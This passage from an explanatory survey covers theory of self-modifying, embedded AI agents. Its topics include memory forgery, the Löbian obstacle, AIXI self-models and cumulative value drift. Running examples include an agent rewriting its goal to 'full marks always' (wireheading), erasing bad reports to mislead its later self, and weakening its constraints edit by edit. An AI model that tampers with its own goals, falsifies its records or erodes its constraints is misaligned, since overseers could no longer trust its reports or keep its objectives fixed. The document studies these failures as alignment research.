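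Forgetting can make randomness useful even when nobody is trying to predict the agent. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) explains that a lone agent that remembers everything never does strictly better by randomising, but an agent that forgets sometimes has to randomise to do its best. Suppose the way to Mill Lane is left at one roundabout and right at the next, but the roundabouts look alike and rain wipes the agent's notebook between them. An agent with a fixed rule turns the same way both times and never arrives. If it turns left with probability p at each roundabout, it arrives with probability p(1 − p), which peaks at a quarter when p is a half, whereas an agent whose notes survived the rain would always arrive.

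Randomness therefore recovers only part of what the agent lost with its memory. It also weakens the check in Theorem 1, because if the agent might have done anything in a given situation, no single recorded action proves that someone has forged the record. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent with a random policy could verify its history.

### How probable is a memory?

An agent that knows its memory may be false has to treat it as evidence. The agent needs to know how likely each possible world was to produce its current memory state. It may not know how many cycles have passed, and the same state may occur more than once.

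Orseau and Ring begin with a passive observer, which takes no actions. They define the probability of a memory state m as

P(m) = Σ w(q) · [ sum of γₜ over every cycle t in which q produces m ]

where the sum runs over all possible worlds q, and w(q) is the weight the observer gives to q in advance. As before, γₜ is the share of the total weight that falls on cycle t. (Their version divides by the sum of the shares, which is 1 here.) A world that always produces m contributes its full weight. If the shares are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, a world that produces m only in the tenth cycle contributes about 4 per cent of its weight. The observer can calculate all this without knowing the time.

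The shares favour early cycles. There is no deep reason for this, but some such preference is necessary because infinitely many cycles can't all have the same positive share.

Adding actions creates a regress. To choose an action, the agent must predict what it will do in the next cycle, when it will have only its new memory. That later self must work out how it reached its memory state, so it must consider every earlier state it might have been in and what it would have done in each. But those earlier choices also depended on predictions about the future. AIXI avoids this regress because it knows its past for certain and has only the future to work out.

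To stop the regress, Orseau and Ring average over every sequence of actions that the agent could have taken, giving equal weight to all sequences of the same length. The agent no longer has to simulate its past selves, but it now ignores what it knows about its own policy, which is the knowledge that let it catch forgeries under Theorem 1. Suppose a world writes the agent's actions into the agent's memory, and the agent always presses the same one of two buttons. After ten cycles, the memory is certain to show ten identical presses, but the formula gives that sequence a weight of only 1/1,024.

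Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities. The Sleeping Beauty problem, a well-known puzzle about memory loss, supports them. A researcher tosses a fair coin and wakes Beauty once if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the researcher wakes her twice and erases her memory of the first waking before the second. Some philosophers say that when she wakes, she should assign heads a probability of one third, while others say one half.

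If the wakings fall in the first two cycles, the formula for a passive observer gives heads a probability of about 0.34. The two cycles have shares of 0.1 and 0.09. The heads world produces her memory state only in the first cycle and the tails world produces it in both, so heads gets 0.1 out of a total of 0.29. Orseau and Ring also consider counting only the first time each world produces a state, which would give one half, but they doubt that this would reflect the probability of a memory in general.

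An agent may be able to act well without settling the question. Tewolde and colleagues examine two ways of pairing an answer to such puzzles with a theory of choice. Under either pairing, an agent that made the best possible plan before losing its memory has no reason to depart from that plan afterwards. However, they prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast general method for doing it. An agent with an inferior plan can also have no reason to depart from it.

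### Planning for a loss of memory

The agent may know in advance that it will soon lose its records. In *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz imagines a traveller who can reach Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. Once the traveller passes through the gate, their beliefs will no longer depend on what they believed before about the route. The traveller can't carry a record through, but can decide beforehand what to believe afterwards.

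A traveller who has come by the mountains and wants accurate beliefs should plan to be certain later that they came that way. This plan would mislead someone who had come by sea, but the traveller knows they didn't. Their later belief will be true, and Schwarz is inclined to call it knowledge, although they will arguably have no evidence for it.

Someone who has to choose a plan before a coin decides the route should instead plan to be unsure. Engineers building a robot for the journey should likewise make it unsure if they don't know which way it will go. A delivery agent that expects rain to wipe its log should therefore write "the fourth parcel is still in the van" into its code as a fixed belief, but its designers can't foresee the state of the van, so they should have it start out unsure.

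Schwarz also considers a traveller who came by sea and knows that the gate will produce vivid memories of mountains. Those memories are no evidence that the traveller came through the mountains, because the traveller would have them either way. Similarly, a signature is no evidence that anyone signed if the agent knows a forger would have supplied it anyway.

But the agent that reads a fixed belief after the wipe cannot tell whether its earlier self was honest, because that earlier self could have planted either a true belief or a false one.

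### Deceiving a later self

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes an official who has done something illegal. She destroys the records and writes false diary entries, expecting to forget the illegal act within months. When investigators question her a year later, she reads the diary and sincerely believes she is innocent.

Her case avoids the paradox of deliberate self-deception, which is that you would have to know about the plan to carry it out and not know about it to be fooled. The official knows about the plan at one time but not at another. Critics object that human self-deception often seems to happen all at once, and that cases like hers lack its usual inner tension. This objection matters little for an agent with a notebook, because it writes an entry at one time and reads the same entry later.

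The delivery agent described so far would not want to do this, because it values real signatures. But that agent weighs the future in the same way every hour. *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) studies people who don't. In the evening, they think an effort tomorrow will be worthwhile. In the morning, the effort is immediate and the benefit is still to come, so they give the benefit less weight and tend to put the effort off. In the evening, they therefore have a reason to make their morning selves more confident than the facts justify.

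Bénabou and Tirole's model works like this. With probability q, a person receives no bad news about their prospects. Otherwise they receive bad news, and will remember it with probability λ (lambda). They can lower λ by avoiding reminders, finding fault with a critic or throwing away a letter. They can lose memories but can't invent them. When they later remember no bad news, there are two possible reasons: there was none, or there was some and they have forgotten it. The first has probability q and the second (1 − q)(1 − λ), so by Bayes' rule the probability that there really was no bad news is

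r = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ))

With q = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, r is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A clean memory therefore raises the probability of good prospects only from 0.50 to 0.56. r would be 1 if the person always remembered bad news and 0.5 if they never did, in which case a clean memory would give them no information.

The person in this model knows that they have a reason to forget. Bénabou and Tirole also describe people who only partly allow for their own forgetting. Someone who allows for half of it would put r at 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and someone who ignores it would put r at 1.

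### What an aware agent gains and loses

Suppose the delivery agent has the same weakness, with made-up numbers. A signature is worth 1. The chance of getting one is normally 0.8, but half the time a neighbour has reported that the recipient is usually away, which lowers it to 0.4. Driving there subtracts 0.35 from the agent's payoff on a clear road and 0.50 in traffic. Clear roads and traffic are equally likely, and the agent finds out which it faces only in the morning. By then it values the signature at only 70 per cent of its worth.

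After a bad report, the evening agent still wants to make the trip if the road is clear, since 0.4 − 0.35 leaves a gain of 0.05. But the morning agent will value the chance of a signature at only 0.28 and stay at the depot. So the evening agent tries to erase the report, and succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

The morning agent knows about this habit. When it finds no report, it puts the chance of a signature at 0.56 × 0.8 + 0.44 × 0.4, or about 0.62, which it counts as 0.44. That is enough for a clear road but not for traffic. If the log were always honest, a clean page would mean a chance of 0.8, which it would count as 0.56, and it would go in either case. By the evening agent's standard, the results are these:

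| Situation | Honest log | Log with erasures |
|---|---|---|
| No bad report, clear road | goes, 0.45 | goes, 0.45 |
| No bad report, traffic | goes, 0.30 | stays, 0 |
| Bad report, clear road | stays, 0 | goes if the report is gone, 0.04 on average |
| Bad report, traffic | stays, 0 | stays, 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Erasing reports gets the agent to set out on some days when it would otherwise have stayed at the depot. But the agent also stops believing a clean page, even when the page is true, and with these numbers this second effect is much larger. Erasure would help the agent only if the road were clear at least 88 per cent of the time, because its doubts would then seldom keep it at the depot.

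Bénabou and Tirole show that someone can be stuck in such a habit. If the morning agent fully trusted a clean page, it would go out into traffic after the evening agent erased a bad report, and the trip would lose 0.10. The evening agent would then lose more than it gained by erasing, so it would leave the report alone and the trust would be justified. If the morning agent instead expects erasures, it stays out of traffic even when the page is clean. The evening agent can then erase safely and does, which confirms the expectation.

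Awareness keeps the agent's estimates right on average. In 40 per cent of all cases, the agent puts the chance of a signature at 0.62 when it is really 0.4, and in 50 per cent it gives the same estimate when the chance is really 0.8. The overestimates and underestimates cancel exactly. An agent that trusted every clean page would only overestimate. But the aware agent is still wrong nearly every time it reads a clean page, and it can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

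The formula also works when someone else forges the signature. Suppose that half of all recipients really sign, and that a customer forges a signature for 80 per cent of the parcels that nobody has signed for. A signature in the log is then real with probability 0.56. The delivery agent loses 2.5 if it leaves a parcel unsigned, so its expected loss from trusting the signature is 0.44 × 2.5, or about 1.1. If it would lose only 1 by visiting Mill Lane, and the visit would show whether the signature is real, it should go. An aware agent would therefore deliver the parcel despite edit C, but it would also make an unnecessary trip every time a signature was real.

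All of this assumes the agent knows how often its records are false. If its estimate of λ is in the notebook, a forger can change that too, and an agent that believes its log is reliable will stop checking. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that friends and therapists can help by remembering facts that a person has reason to forget. The depot could likewise keep a copy of the log. But the agent would have to remember to ask for the copy, and it could read the reply only after someone had written it in the notebook.

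## Whether an agent can predict itself after an edit

Even with a trustworthy log, an agent can misjudge an edit if it doesn't know what it will do afterwards. The delivery agent valued edit A ("full marks always") at only 1.5 because it predicted that it would be parked after the edit. The guarantee for realistic agents assumes they can make such predictions. An embedded agent might learn to make them by proving how the edited code will behave, or by learning from experience how edits change its behavior.

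### An agent that acts only on proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) starts from Orseau and Ring's model, where an agent's future versions are part of the environment. Such an agent can't assume that its later self will act well. It has to establish this even if it doesn't edit its code, because the unchanged agent an hour later is also one of its future versions.

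Their agent has a *fallback policy*, which supplies a safe default action, and a *suggester*, which may be clever but nobody fully trusts. The suggester proposes an action with a formal proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof, then takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default if it isn't. If the delivery agent's default is to park, worth 7.5, the suggester might propose driving to 12 Mill Lane and prove from the agent's axioms that this is worth 10.

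Now suppose the proposed action is edit B, which puts the goal line in another notation, and the edited agent will also have a suggester and check its proofs. The natural argument for approving the edit runs as follows:

1. The edit installs the new version, so its value depends on what the new version does.
2. The new version's default is at least as good as the present default.
3. Whatever the new version observes, it will either take its default action or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
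4. Whatever the new version proves is true.
5. The new version will therefore do at least as well as the present default.

Steps 1 and 2 are assumptions about the world and the edit. Fallenstein and Soares also allow for a chance that the new version breaks down, and give that case a fixed value. The agent can establish step 3 by reading the new version's code. But if the new version uses the same proof system, step 4 requires the agent to prove, within that system, that the system proves only truths.

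### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that limits what a proof system can prove about its own reliability. It applies to any standard proof system strong enough for arithmetic. If the system can prove "if P has a proof in this system, then P is true", it can already prove P. The system can therefore prove that its own proofs of P are reliable only when it can prove P anyway.

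The reasoning uses a statement S that refers to itself: "If this system proves S, then P is true."

1. If the system proved S, it could also prove that it had done so. Combining this with S would give it a proof of P.
2. By assumption, the system can prove that if P has a proof, then P is true. So it can show that if it proves S, P is true.
3. That is exactly what S states, so the system has now proved S.
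4. By step 1, it can therefore prove P.

If a system could prove step 4 of the argument for edit B about itself, for every statement, it could prove any statement, including 0 = 1. It could then also "prove" that edit A was an improvement, so its proofs would offer no protection. A consistent system therefore can't prove step 4 for every statement, and the agent can't use this argument to approve a successor with the same proof system, however harmless the edit. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. Fallenstein and Soares find that the Gödel machine faces it too.

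### Postponing a delivery forever

The obvious repair is to give the agent step 4 as an axiom. Fallenstein and Soares explain the danger with an agent that wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. Suppose, similarly, that the delivery agent only wants the fourth parcel to reach Mill Lane eventually. Its default is to deliver now, but it can also wait an hour, which leaves its code and situation unchanged. It can then reason like this:

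1. If it waits, then in an hour it will either deliver the parcel or have a proof that waiting again is just as good.
2. Whatever it proves is true, so the parcel will arrive eventually in either case.
3. Waiting is therefore as good as delivering now.

The agent waits. An hour later it is in the same situation and reasons the same way, so it waits again, and the parcel never leaves the van. This problem, called the *procrastination paradox*, arises because the agent always relies on a later self to act, and that later self does the same.

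An agent with an ordinary proof system can't complete step 2, so it takes its default and delivers the parcel. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents the paradox, and any method that avoids the obstacle must prevent the paradox some other way. Using probabilities instead of proofs isn't enough. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system designed by Paul Christiano and colleagues to avoid the obstacle is vulnerable to almost the same postponement.

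### Partial solutions

One way to limit the agent's trust is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be standard set theory, let T₁ add the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. But after seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way. If the delivery agent counts as a new successor every hour, even when it hasn't changed, it would use up its seven steps in seven hours.

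A more promising solution uses an infinite sequence of proof systems, each of which can trust the next. Fallenstein showed in 2013 that such a sequence exists and that all its systems prove only truths. The agent can then justify any number of rewrites. But the trust covers only statements that a finite check could refute, such as "the AI never destroys the world". No finite wait can refute "the parcel will arrive eventually", so the agent can't use this trust to justify waiting forever.

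Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of discounted totals can take the required form, because the agent can limit how much anything after a given hour could change the total. The utilities and discounts must be computable fractions. They say that this leads to a result like the one they wanted, but they don't give the full proof. They regard a fully satisfactory solution as an open problem.

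### What the agent can prove about edit A

The Löbian obstacle doesn't stop the agent from rejecting edit A. With the usual round as its default, the agent couldn't justify the edit from true axioms, and neither could the Gödel machine.

The agent could also prove that edit A leads to parking, though this is an inference from the design and not a result in the paper. After the edit, every plan gets the maximum score, and the code selects parking when plans tie. The agent can see this from the code without trusting any later reasoning. More generally, it can prove how a successor will behave if the successor is simple enough to check case by case. The obstacle matters most for successors that reason at least as well as the agent, which are often the ones it would most like to create.

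However, a proof about edit A is only as reliable as the agent's axioms. Fallenstein and Soares put nearly all of the agent's knowledge about the environment into its definition of expected utility. If that definition describes the wrong code, the agent can reason validly and still reach a false conclusion about its actual notebook. It may need experience to find the mistake.

### Why AIXI can't learn what an edit does to it

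AIXI learns about its environment but not about itself. Each of its hypotheses takes the agent's actions as given and predicts only what the agent will observe, so no action can be evidence for or against a hypothesis. When AIXI plans, it assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

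Edit A can have the same effect as the radiation. Suppose the delivery agent has made the edit several times and a technician has restored the goal line each time. The log records that the agent parked after every edit. An agent that planned like AIXI would treat parking as a bad choice that it need not repeat. However many such records it had, it would value the edit at 6, the same as no edit, just as Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent did.

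AIXI could learn that an edit had broken the connection between the command to drive and the engine, because its hypotheses can represent a command that no longer produces the usual observations. They can't represent an edit that changes which command AIXI selects.

Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant, which Wyeth calls *hardened AIXI*, that recalculates at every step which actions it would have chosen in the past. If the actions taken were different, it can attribute the difference to the environment. After a technician restored its goal line, a delivery agent of this kind could work out that it would have driven, see that it had parked, and conclude that the edit had taken its actions out of its control. It could not conclude this while edit A was in force, because it would then calculate that it would have chosen to park.

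### Predicting actions and observations together

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter examine a more direct remedy, *joint AIXI*, which uses a single mixture of hypotheses to predict the whole sequence of actions and observations. A hypothesis gains weight if it predicted both the agent's actions and its observations.

Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so it may have no hypothesis that describes how it chooses its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, and ask whether the agent still learns to predict its observations.

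In about the simplest possible test world, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. AIXI's ordinary mixture learns this world whatever the agent does. But for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's mixture provably never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match the action. These sequences are uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one, so the proof doesn't show that joint AIXI fails to learn when it picks its own actions.

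Wyeth and Hutter prove that the agent eventually learns any deterministic environment, even with an adversary picking the actions, if it rescales the mixture's probabilities so that they always add up to 1. They think it is unlikely to also learn environments that involve chance, but that question is still open.

These results cover only predictions of observations, but to judge edit A, the delivery agent needs to predict its own actions. Joint AIXI also doesn't directly use predictions of its own actions when it plans. Like AIXI, it assumes that it will pick the best action at every later step. So joint AIXI might learn to predict that it would park after edit A, and still value the edit as if it would drive.

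### Beliefs about whole universes

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues construct agents whose hypotheses can include the agents themselves. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, a single rule that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent gives each universe a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every action and every observation. The weighted mixture of universes includes a *self-model*, which gives the probability of each action the agent might take next.

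The main guarantee requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the true universe, with the agent in it, is among the agent's hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions of the entire future, including its own actions, then converge to the true probabilities. A known bound also limits the total expected error over all time, to at most 10 bits if the true universe starts with a weight of 1/1,024. The agent must also give every finite history a nonzero probability, so that it can work out what would follow from any action it is considering.

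The grain of truth is hard to secure because the agent's beliefs affect what it does. If we add a universe to its hypotheses, the agent may behave differently, and the true universe is then a different one. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem in two ways, both for collections of hypotheses that include every computable universe. Each solution uses an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle:

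- A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. It has to assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish.
- A *reflective universal inductor* answers questions about the agent's own mixture of universes. It avoids the arbitrary outputs, but all agents that use it must start with the same weights and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

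MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* points out a more basic limitation of real agents, which is that a self-model accurate in every detail would have to be as big as the whole agent.

If the grain-of-truth condition holds, the delivery agent could learn about edit A from experience. If it kept making the edit and a technician kept restoring the goal line, its self-model would come to predict that the agent parks after the edit. Meulemans and colleagues don't discuss this application of the convergence theorem, since they are mainly interested in how agents predict one another.

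### Does the agent use its self-model?

An accurate self-model helps only if the agent uses it to plan. Meulemans and colleagues describe one agent that ignores its self-model and plans as if it will choose the best action at every future step. Others plan as if they will choose freely for a fixed number of steps, and use the self-model for everything after that.

Suppose the delivery agent's self-model firmly predicts that it will park most of the time after edit A and score 0.1 an hour, however it behaves at first. As before, the usual round scores 0.6 an hour, γ is 0.9 and leaving the goal line alone is worth 6. The value the agent gives to edit A then depends on how far ahead it plans:

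| Steps the agent assumes it will choose freely | Value of edit A | Loss compared with no edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| All | 6 | 0 |

An agent that plans one step ahead gives edit A the same value as the realistic agent did. Planning further ahead usually improves decisions, but here it makes the agent overestimate its control over its edited self. Meulemans and colleagues prove that as agents plan further ahead, they approach the policy that is best according to their own beliefs. But that standard assumes that the agent will keep choosing its own actions. Wyeth prefers one-step planning because it doesn't assume that the agent will control all of its future actions.

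The drawback is that the agent may trust itself too little. In Wyeth's "sink or swim" example, an agent wants to cross to another island. It swims well, but once in the water it could choose to sink. If it isn't sure it will choose to swim, it may stay on the shore and never learn what it would have chosen.

The delivery agent could get stuck in the same way over a useful edit. Suppose faster code would be worth 7 if the agent kept delivering and 1.5 if it parked. The agent should install the code only if it is at least 82 per cent sure it will keep delivering. At 80 per cent, it expects 5.9 from the edit, so it keeps its old code and gains no evidence that could change its mind. An agent that planned every step would install the code, but it would also keep walking into the radioactive rooms. Wyeth suspects this trade-off is unavoidable.

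Researchers have tried to prove that an agent planning one step ahead will eventually do as well as one that plans every step. An earlier proof, for an agent called Self-AIXI, assumed roughly that the agent's self-model doesn't predict much worse future performance after an unusual action. Wyeth objects that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, and Meulemans and colleagues report that the assumption fails for mixtures like AIXI's. Wyeth proposed a different theorem, for agents that are nearly certain they will keep planning in the same way. Wyeth later found that the proof has a gap, because such an agent can undervalue actions it never takes, and now doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

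### Evidence about an edit the agent has never made

The convergence guarantee applies only to histories that occur. If the delivery agent never makes edit A, its experience may never correct a false belief about what would happen if it did. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of behaving, there are beliefs that make it look best and that the agent's experience never contradicts. So an agent could avoid a harmless edit forever because it wrongly expected a disaster.

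Wrongly believing that edit A is harmless is more dangerous. The agent may then make the edit, and its self-model will soon learn that it parks. But by then the goal line reads "full marks always", so the agent has no use for the discovery. The agent can benefit from experience of edit A only if it gets its old goal back with the log intact, or if it sees the effects without undergoing the edit.

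The agent could therefore try the edit for an hour, with a timer set to restore the goal line afterwards. If it drove its round while making the edit and scored 0.1 instead of 0.6 in the following hour, it would lose 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, compared with 4.5 for a permanent edit. The agent would have no reason to stop the timer after this edit, but it would after edit D (the new reading of "address").

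The agent could also predict its own behaviour by watching another van. Meulemans and colleagues' agents can treat what similar agents do as evidence about themselves. A universe with two copies of one program is simpler to describe than a universe with two unrelated programs, so it tends to get a higher prior probability. Suppose the delivery agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other van runs the same code, and that different code would make the same choice half the time. After ten matching choices, the probability of shared code rises to about 99 per cent. If the other van then makes edit A and parks, the delivery agent has good evidence that it would park too. AIXI could learn from the same observations that the other van parks, but it would still plan as if it could choose to drive.

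Wyeth argues that an agent need not start out certain that it is part of its world. Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about its own policy and its environment. If it has a reflective oracle, the probability it assigns to any history is within a constant factor of the probability assigned by an agent that predicts both together. It can therefore learn that it is embedded.

An agent's code would be the most direct evidence of what it will do. An agent that reads its own code may become almost certain of its next action, and must then consider alternatives that it thinks it will almost never take. Wyeth leaves open how well the agent would reason about those alternatives.

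### Learning an edit's value without a self-model

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, has no model of the world or of itself. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action and usually picks the action with the highest prediction. Suppose the manager supplies the delivery agent's rewards, so rewriting the goal line doesn't change them. If low total rewards have followed edit A, an agent like AIQI could learn to avoid the edit without representing why it is harmful.

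This kind of learning is slow because the agent has to wait for the rewards. With γ at 0.9 and a cut-off of one per cent, it needs 44 hours of rewards to score a single edit. A short trial would mislead it. If a timer restored the goal line after an hour, the total would include only one hour of parking, so a permanent edit would look much less harmful than it is. In a related result, Kim and Lee prove that if AIQI learns from records that another policy produced, it may learn how good each action is for an agent that follows that policy, and so behave badly even where a good policy exists.

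Kim and Lee prove that if AIQI has a grain of truth and sometimes acts at random, it will eventually do nearly as well as possible from whatever situation it is in. They also show that random exploration removes the need for the disputed assumption about Self-AIXI. An agent that sometimes acts at random will eventually try actions it would otherwise avoid, and may find that they turn out well.

The agent will also eventually make edit A. Suppose that each hour the delivery agent has a 3 per cent chance of choosing at random among edit A, edit B and no edit. Even if it thinks edit A is the worst option, it has a 1 per cent chance of making that edit each hour, and about a 63 per cent chance of making it within 100 hours. Kim and Lee's guarantee assumes that the agent keeps running the same program, so it doesn't cover what happens after the edit. A designer could exclude edits from the random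 choices, but the agent would then have to learn about them in some other way.

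## Whether small errors add up over many edits

An edit that relies on a slightly wrong prediction, or is slightly worse than the best available one, may do little harm. But an agent may edit itself thousands of times, and each new version chooses the next edit. Can the agent end up with different goals even if every version judged edits by the goals it had at the time?

### Gandhi and the pills

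In Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the pacifist Gandhi refuses an offer of a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He is then offered the same sum for a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He accepts because he could give the money to charity, and he is willing to take five such pills but no more. After taking them, he cares slightly less about pacifism and is willing to take another five. This repeats until he is a murderer, even though he approved of each pill when he took it.

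*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018) applies the story to an AI system that weakens one of its constraints to improve its performance. The system is confident that 95 per cent of the constraint's original strength is safe. Its successor weakens the constraint by the same proportion, to 90.25 per cent. At that rate, less than half of the original strength is left after 14 rounds.

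A Gandhi who foresaw that the first pill leads to the hundredth, and judged that outcome by his present values, would either refuse the first pill or arrange for someone to stop him after the fifth. So this kind of drift requires an error. Here, the agent fails to predict that weakening a constraint will make its next version more willing to weaken it again. One commenter on the 2018 post objected that almost any AI would want to avoid such drift, so its designers need not solve the problem first. But wanting to avoid drift is not enough if the system can't predict it. Another commenter replied that some changes may be corrections, as when an agent adjusts one value to make it consistent with the others.

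### Four kinds of imperfection

Theorem 16, the guarantee for realistic agents, assumes an agent that optimises perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) ask what happens if the agent optimises slightly imperfectly, in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They use Everitt and colleagues' model of policy modification and judge every later policy by the original utility function. The loss at time t is the best value available from then on minus the value the agent can expect, without discounting back to the start.

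They define four imperfect agents, where ε (epsilon) is the largest error allowed:

- An *ε-optimizer* makes choices that may be worth up to ε less than the best choice.
- An *ε-misaligned* agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function may be wrong by up to ε in each cycle.
- An *ε-ignorant* agent optimises perfectly, but the probabilities it gives to its next observations may be wrong by up to ε.
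- An *impatient* agent optimises perfectly, but discounts the future more heavily than it should.

The table gives their limits on the loss. In the last row, c is the correct discount factor and k is the number of cycles after which the agent's own discounting halves the weight of a score.

| Agent | Limit on the loss at time t | Example with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimizer | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, or 1/(1 − γ) if that is smaller | ε = 0.1: 0.1 at first, 10 by hour 45 |
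| ε-misaligned | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: 0.2 |
| ε-ignorant | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.01: 1.7 |
| Impatient | about (2cᵏ − 1)/(1 − c) | c = 0.99: 87 out of a possible 100 |

Impatience can lead an agent to choose a much worse option. An agent with a discount of 0.9 would rather have full marks for seven hours and nothing afterwards than nothing for seven hours and full marks forever after. With the correct discount of 0.99, the first option is worth 7 and the second is worth 93.

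But only the ε-optimizer's limit grows with time. The other three agents optimise perfectly by their own slightly wrong standards, so they never accept an edit that does worse by those standards. Their errors are no larger at hour 1,000 than at hour 1, and editing adds nothing to the loss.

### Why the loss can grow exponentially

An ε-optimizer tolerates a loss of up to ε in present value, and discounting reduces the present value of distant losses. With γ at 0.9, a loss of 1 that is 22 hours away counts for about 0.1 now, so an agent that tolerates 0.1 may install a successor that will lead to the full loss 22 hours later. In general, a loss of δ at time t counts as γᵗ⁻¹·δ at the start. This can't exceed ε, so δ can't exceed ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

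Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this limit. Suppose the delivery agent earns 1 for every hour it drives and 0 for every hour it is parked, and ε is 0.1. Each of its policies installs the next one. The first 44 policies drive, and all the later ones park. Discounted to the start, all that parking loses only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or 0.097, which is within the first policy's tolerance of 0.1.

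| Hour | Loss of this self-editing agent | Limit if the agent can edit itself | Limit if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 23 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.10 |
| 34 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 |

The last column describes an agent that keeps one policy and whose choices are within 0.1 of the best in every situation. Driving for 44 hours and then parking would not qualify, because that policy falls short by 10 at hour 45. The self-editing agent avoids this requirement because it starts with a policy that meets the standard and then switches to policies that don't.

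The limit grows faster when the agent discounts more heavily. It doubles about every 6.6 hours at γ = 0.9 and about every 69 hours at γ = 0.99.

Whether the loss matters depends on why the agent discounts. Measured from hour 1, the whole decline amounts to a loss of less than 0.1, so a designer who really cares that little about the future has lost almost nothing. But a designer may have added discounting only because planning for the distant future takes too much computing, and would then still care about hour 45 when it arrives.

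The limit is also an average over what the agent may observe, so the damage can come much sooner in an unlikely case. Suppose there is a 1% chance of fog in the first hour. The agent could install a policy that parks forever if it sees fog, because the expected loss is only 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. If the fog comes, the agent loses everything from the second hour on.

### What the result assumes

Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any edit to its policy at any time, and that nobody corrects it. They also assume, as in Theorem 16, that the edits have no side effects and that the agent acts on its environment from outside. They suspect that an embedded agent with limited editing abilities could achieve almost any edit given enough time, but they don't prove this.

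Their worst-case analysis shows that a small error at the start doesn't guarantee that losses stay small, but it doesn't show that a typical agent deteriorates. In the worst case, all the errors push the agent towards parking, whereas random errors might partly cancel. They also work out examples with random errors for misaligned and ignorant agents, and the average loss is still within a constant factor of the worst case. They don't do this for ε-optimizers, the only agents whose losses grow.

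### The utility–learning tension

Self-editing can also damage an agent's ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study edits that enlarge the set of rules an agent can consider. Such an edit may raise the agent's score on the evidence it has while making that evidence a worse guide to new cases. They call this the *utility–learning tension*.

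Suppose the delivery agent wants to predict which recipients will be at home. It begins with rules of the form "people answer at every house from number k upwards". If one of these rules fits a long log, it will probably work tomorrow. The agent then edits itself so it can add exceptions for individual houses. Every exception improves the fit to the log, but with unlimited exceptions the agent could fit any log at all, and a perfect fit would not help it predict anything about houses it hasn't visited.

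The *VC dimension* measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of cases for which a family of rules can match every possible combination of yes and no answers. The house-number rules have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them gives "yes" for a lower number and "no" for a higher one. If exceptions and houses are both unlimited, the dimension is infinite.

Let G be the set of all rules in all the families that the agent could reach through edits its utility function would lead it to make. Theorem 1 states that reliable learning survives if and only if there is a finite number K such that

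VC(G) ≤ K

Learning is reliable here if a known number of examples is enough to find, with high probability, a rule nearly as good as the best one in G, however the cases are distributed. The limit on VC dimension has to apply to G as a whole, because an endless series of one-rule families could together contain every rule, even though each family has a VC dimension of 0.

The margin of error is roughly √((K + ln(1/δ))/m), leaving out a constant, where m is the number of examples and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.11 if K is 10. If edits raise K to 1,000, the margin is about 1, which is useless because an error rate must lie between 0 and 1.

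Wang and colleagues prove that a utility-seeking agent can cross this boundary if its utility function includes an explicit bonus for flexibility and it can always find an edit that adds flexibility without fitting the evidence worse. Without the bonus, they show only that nothing prevents the agent from crossing unless someone imposes a cap. An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn. As they acknowledge, modern neural networks often predict well even when worst-case theory provides no useful guarantee.

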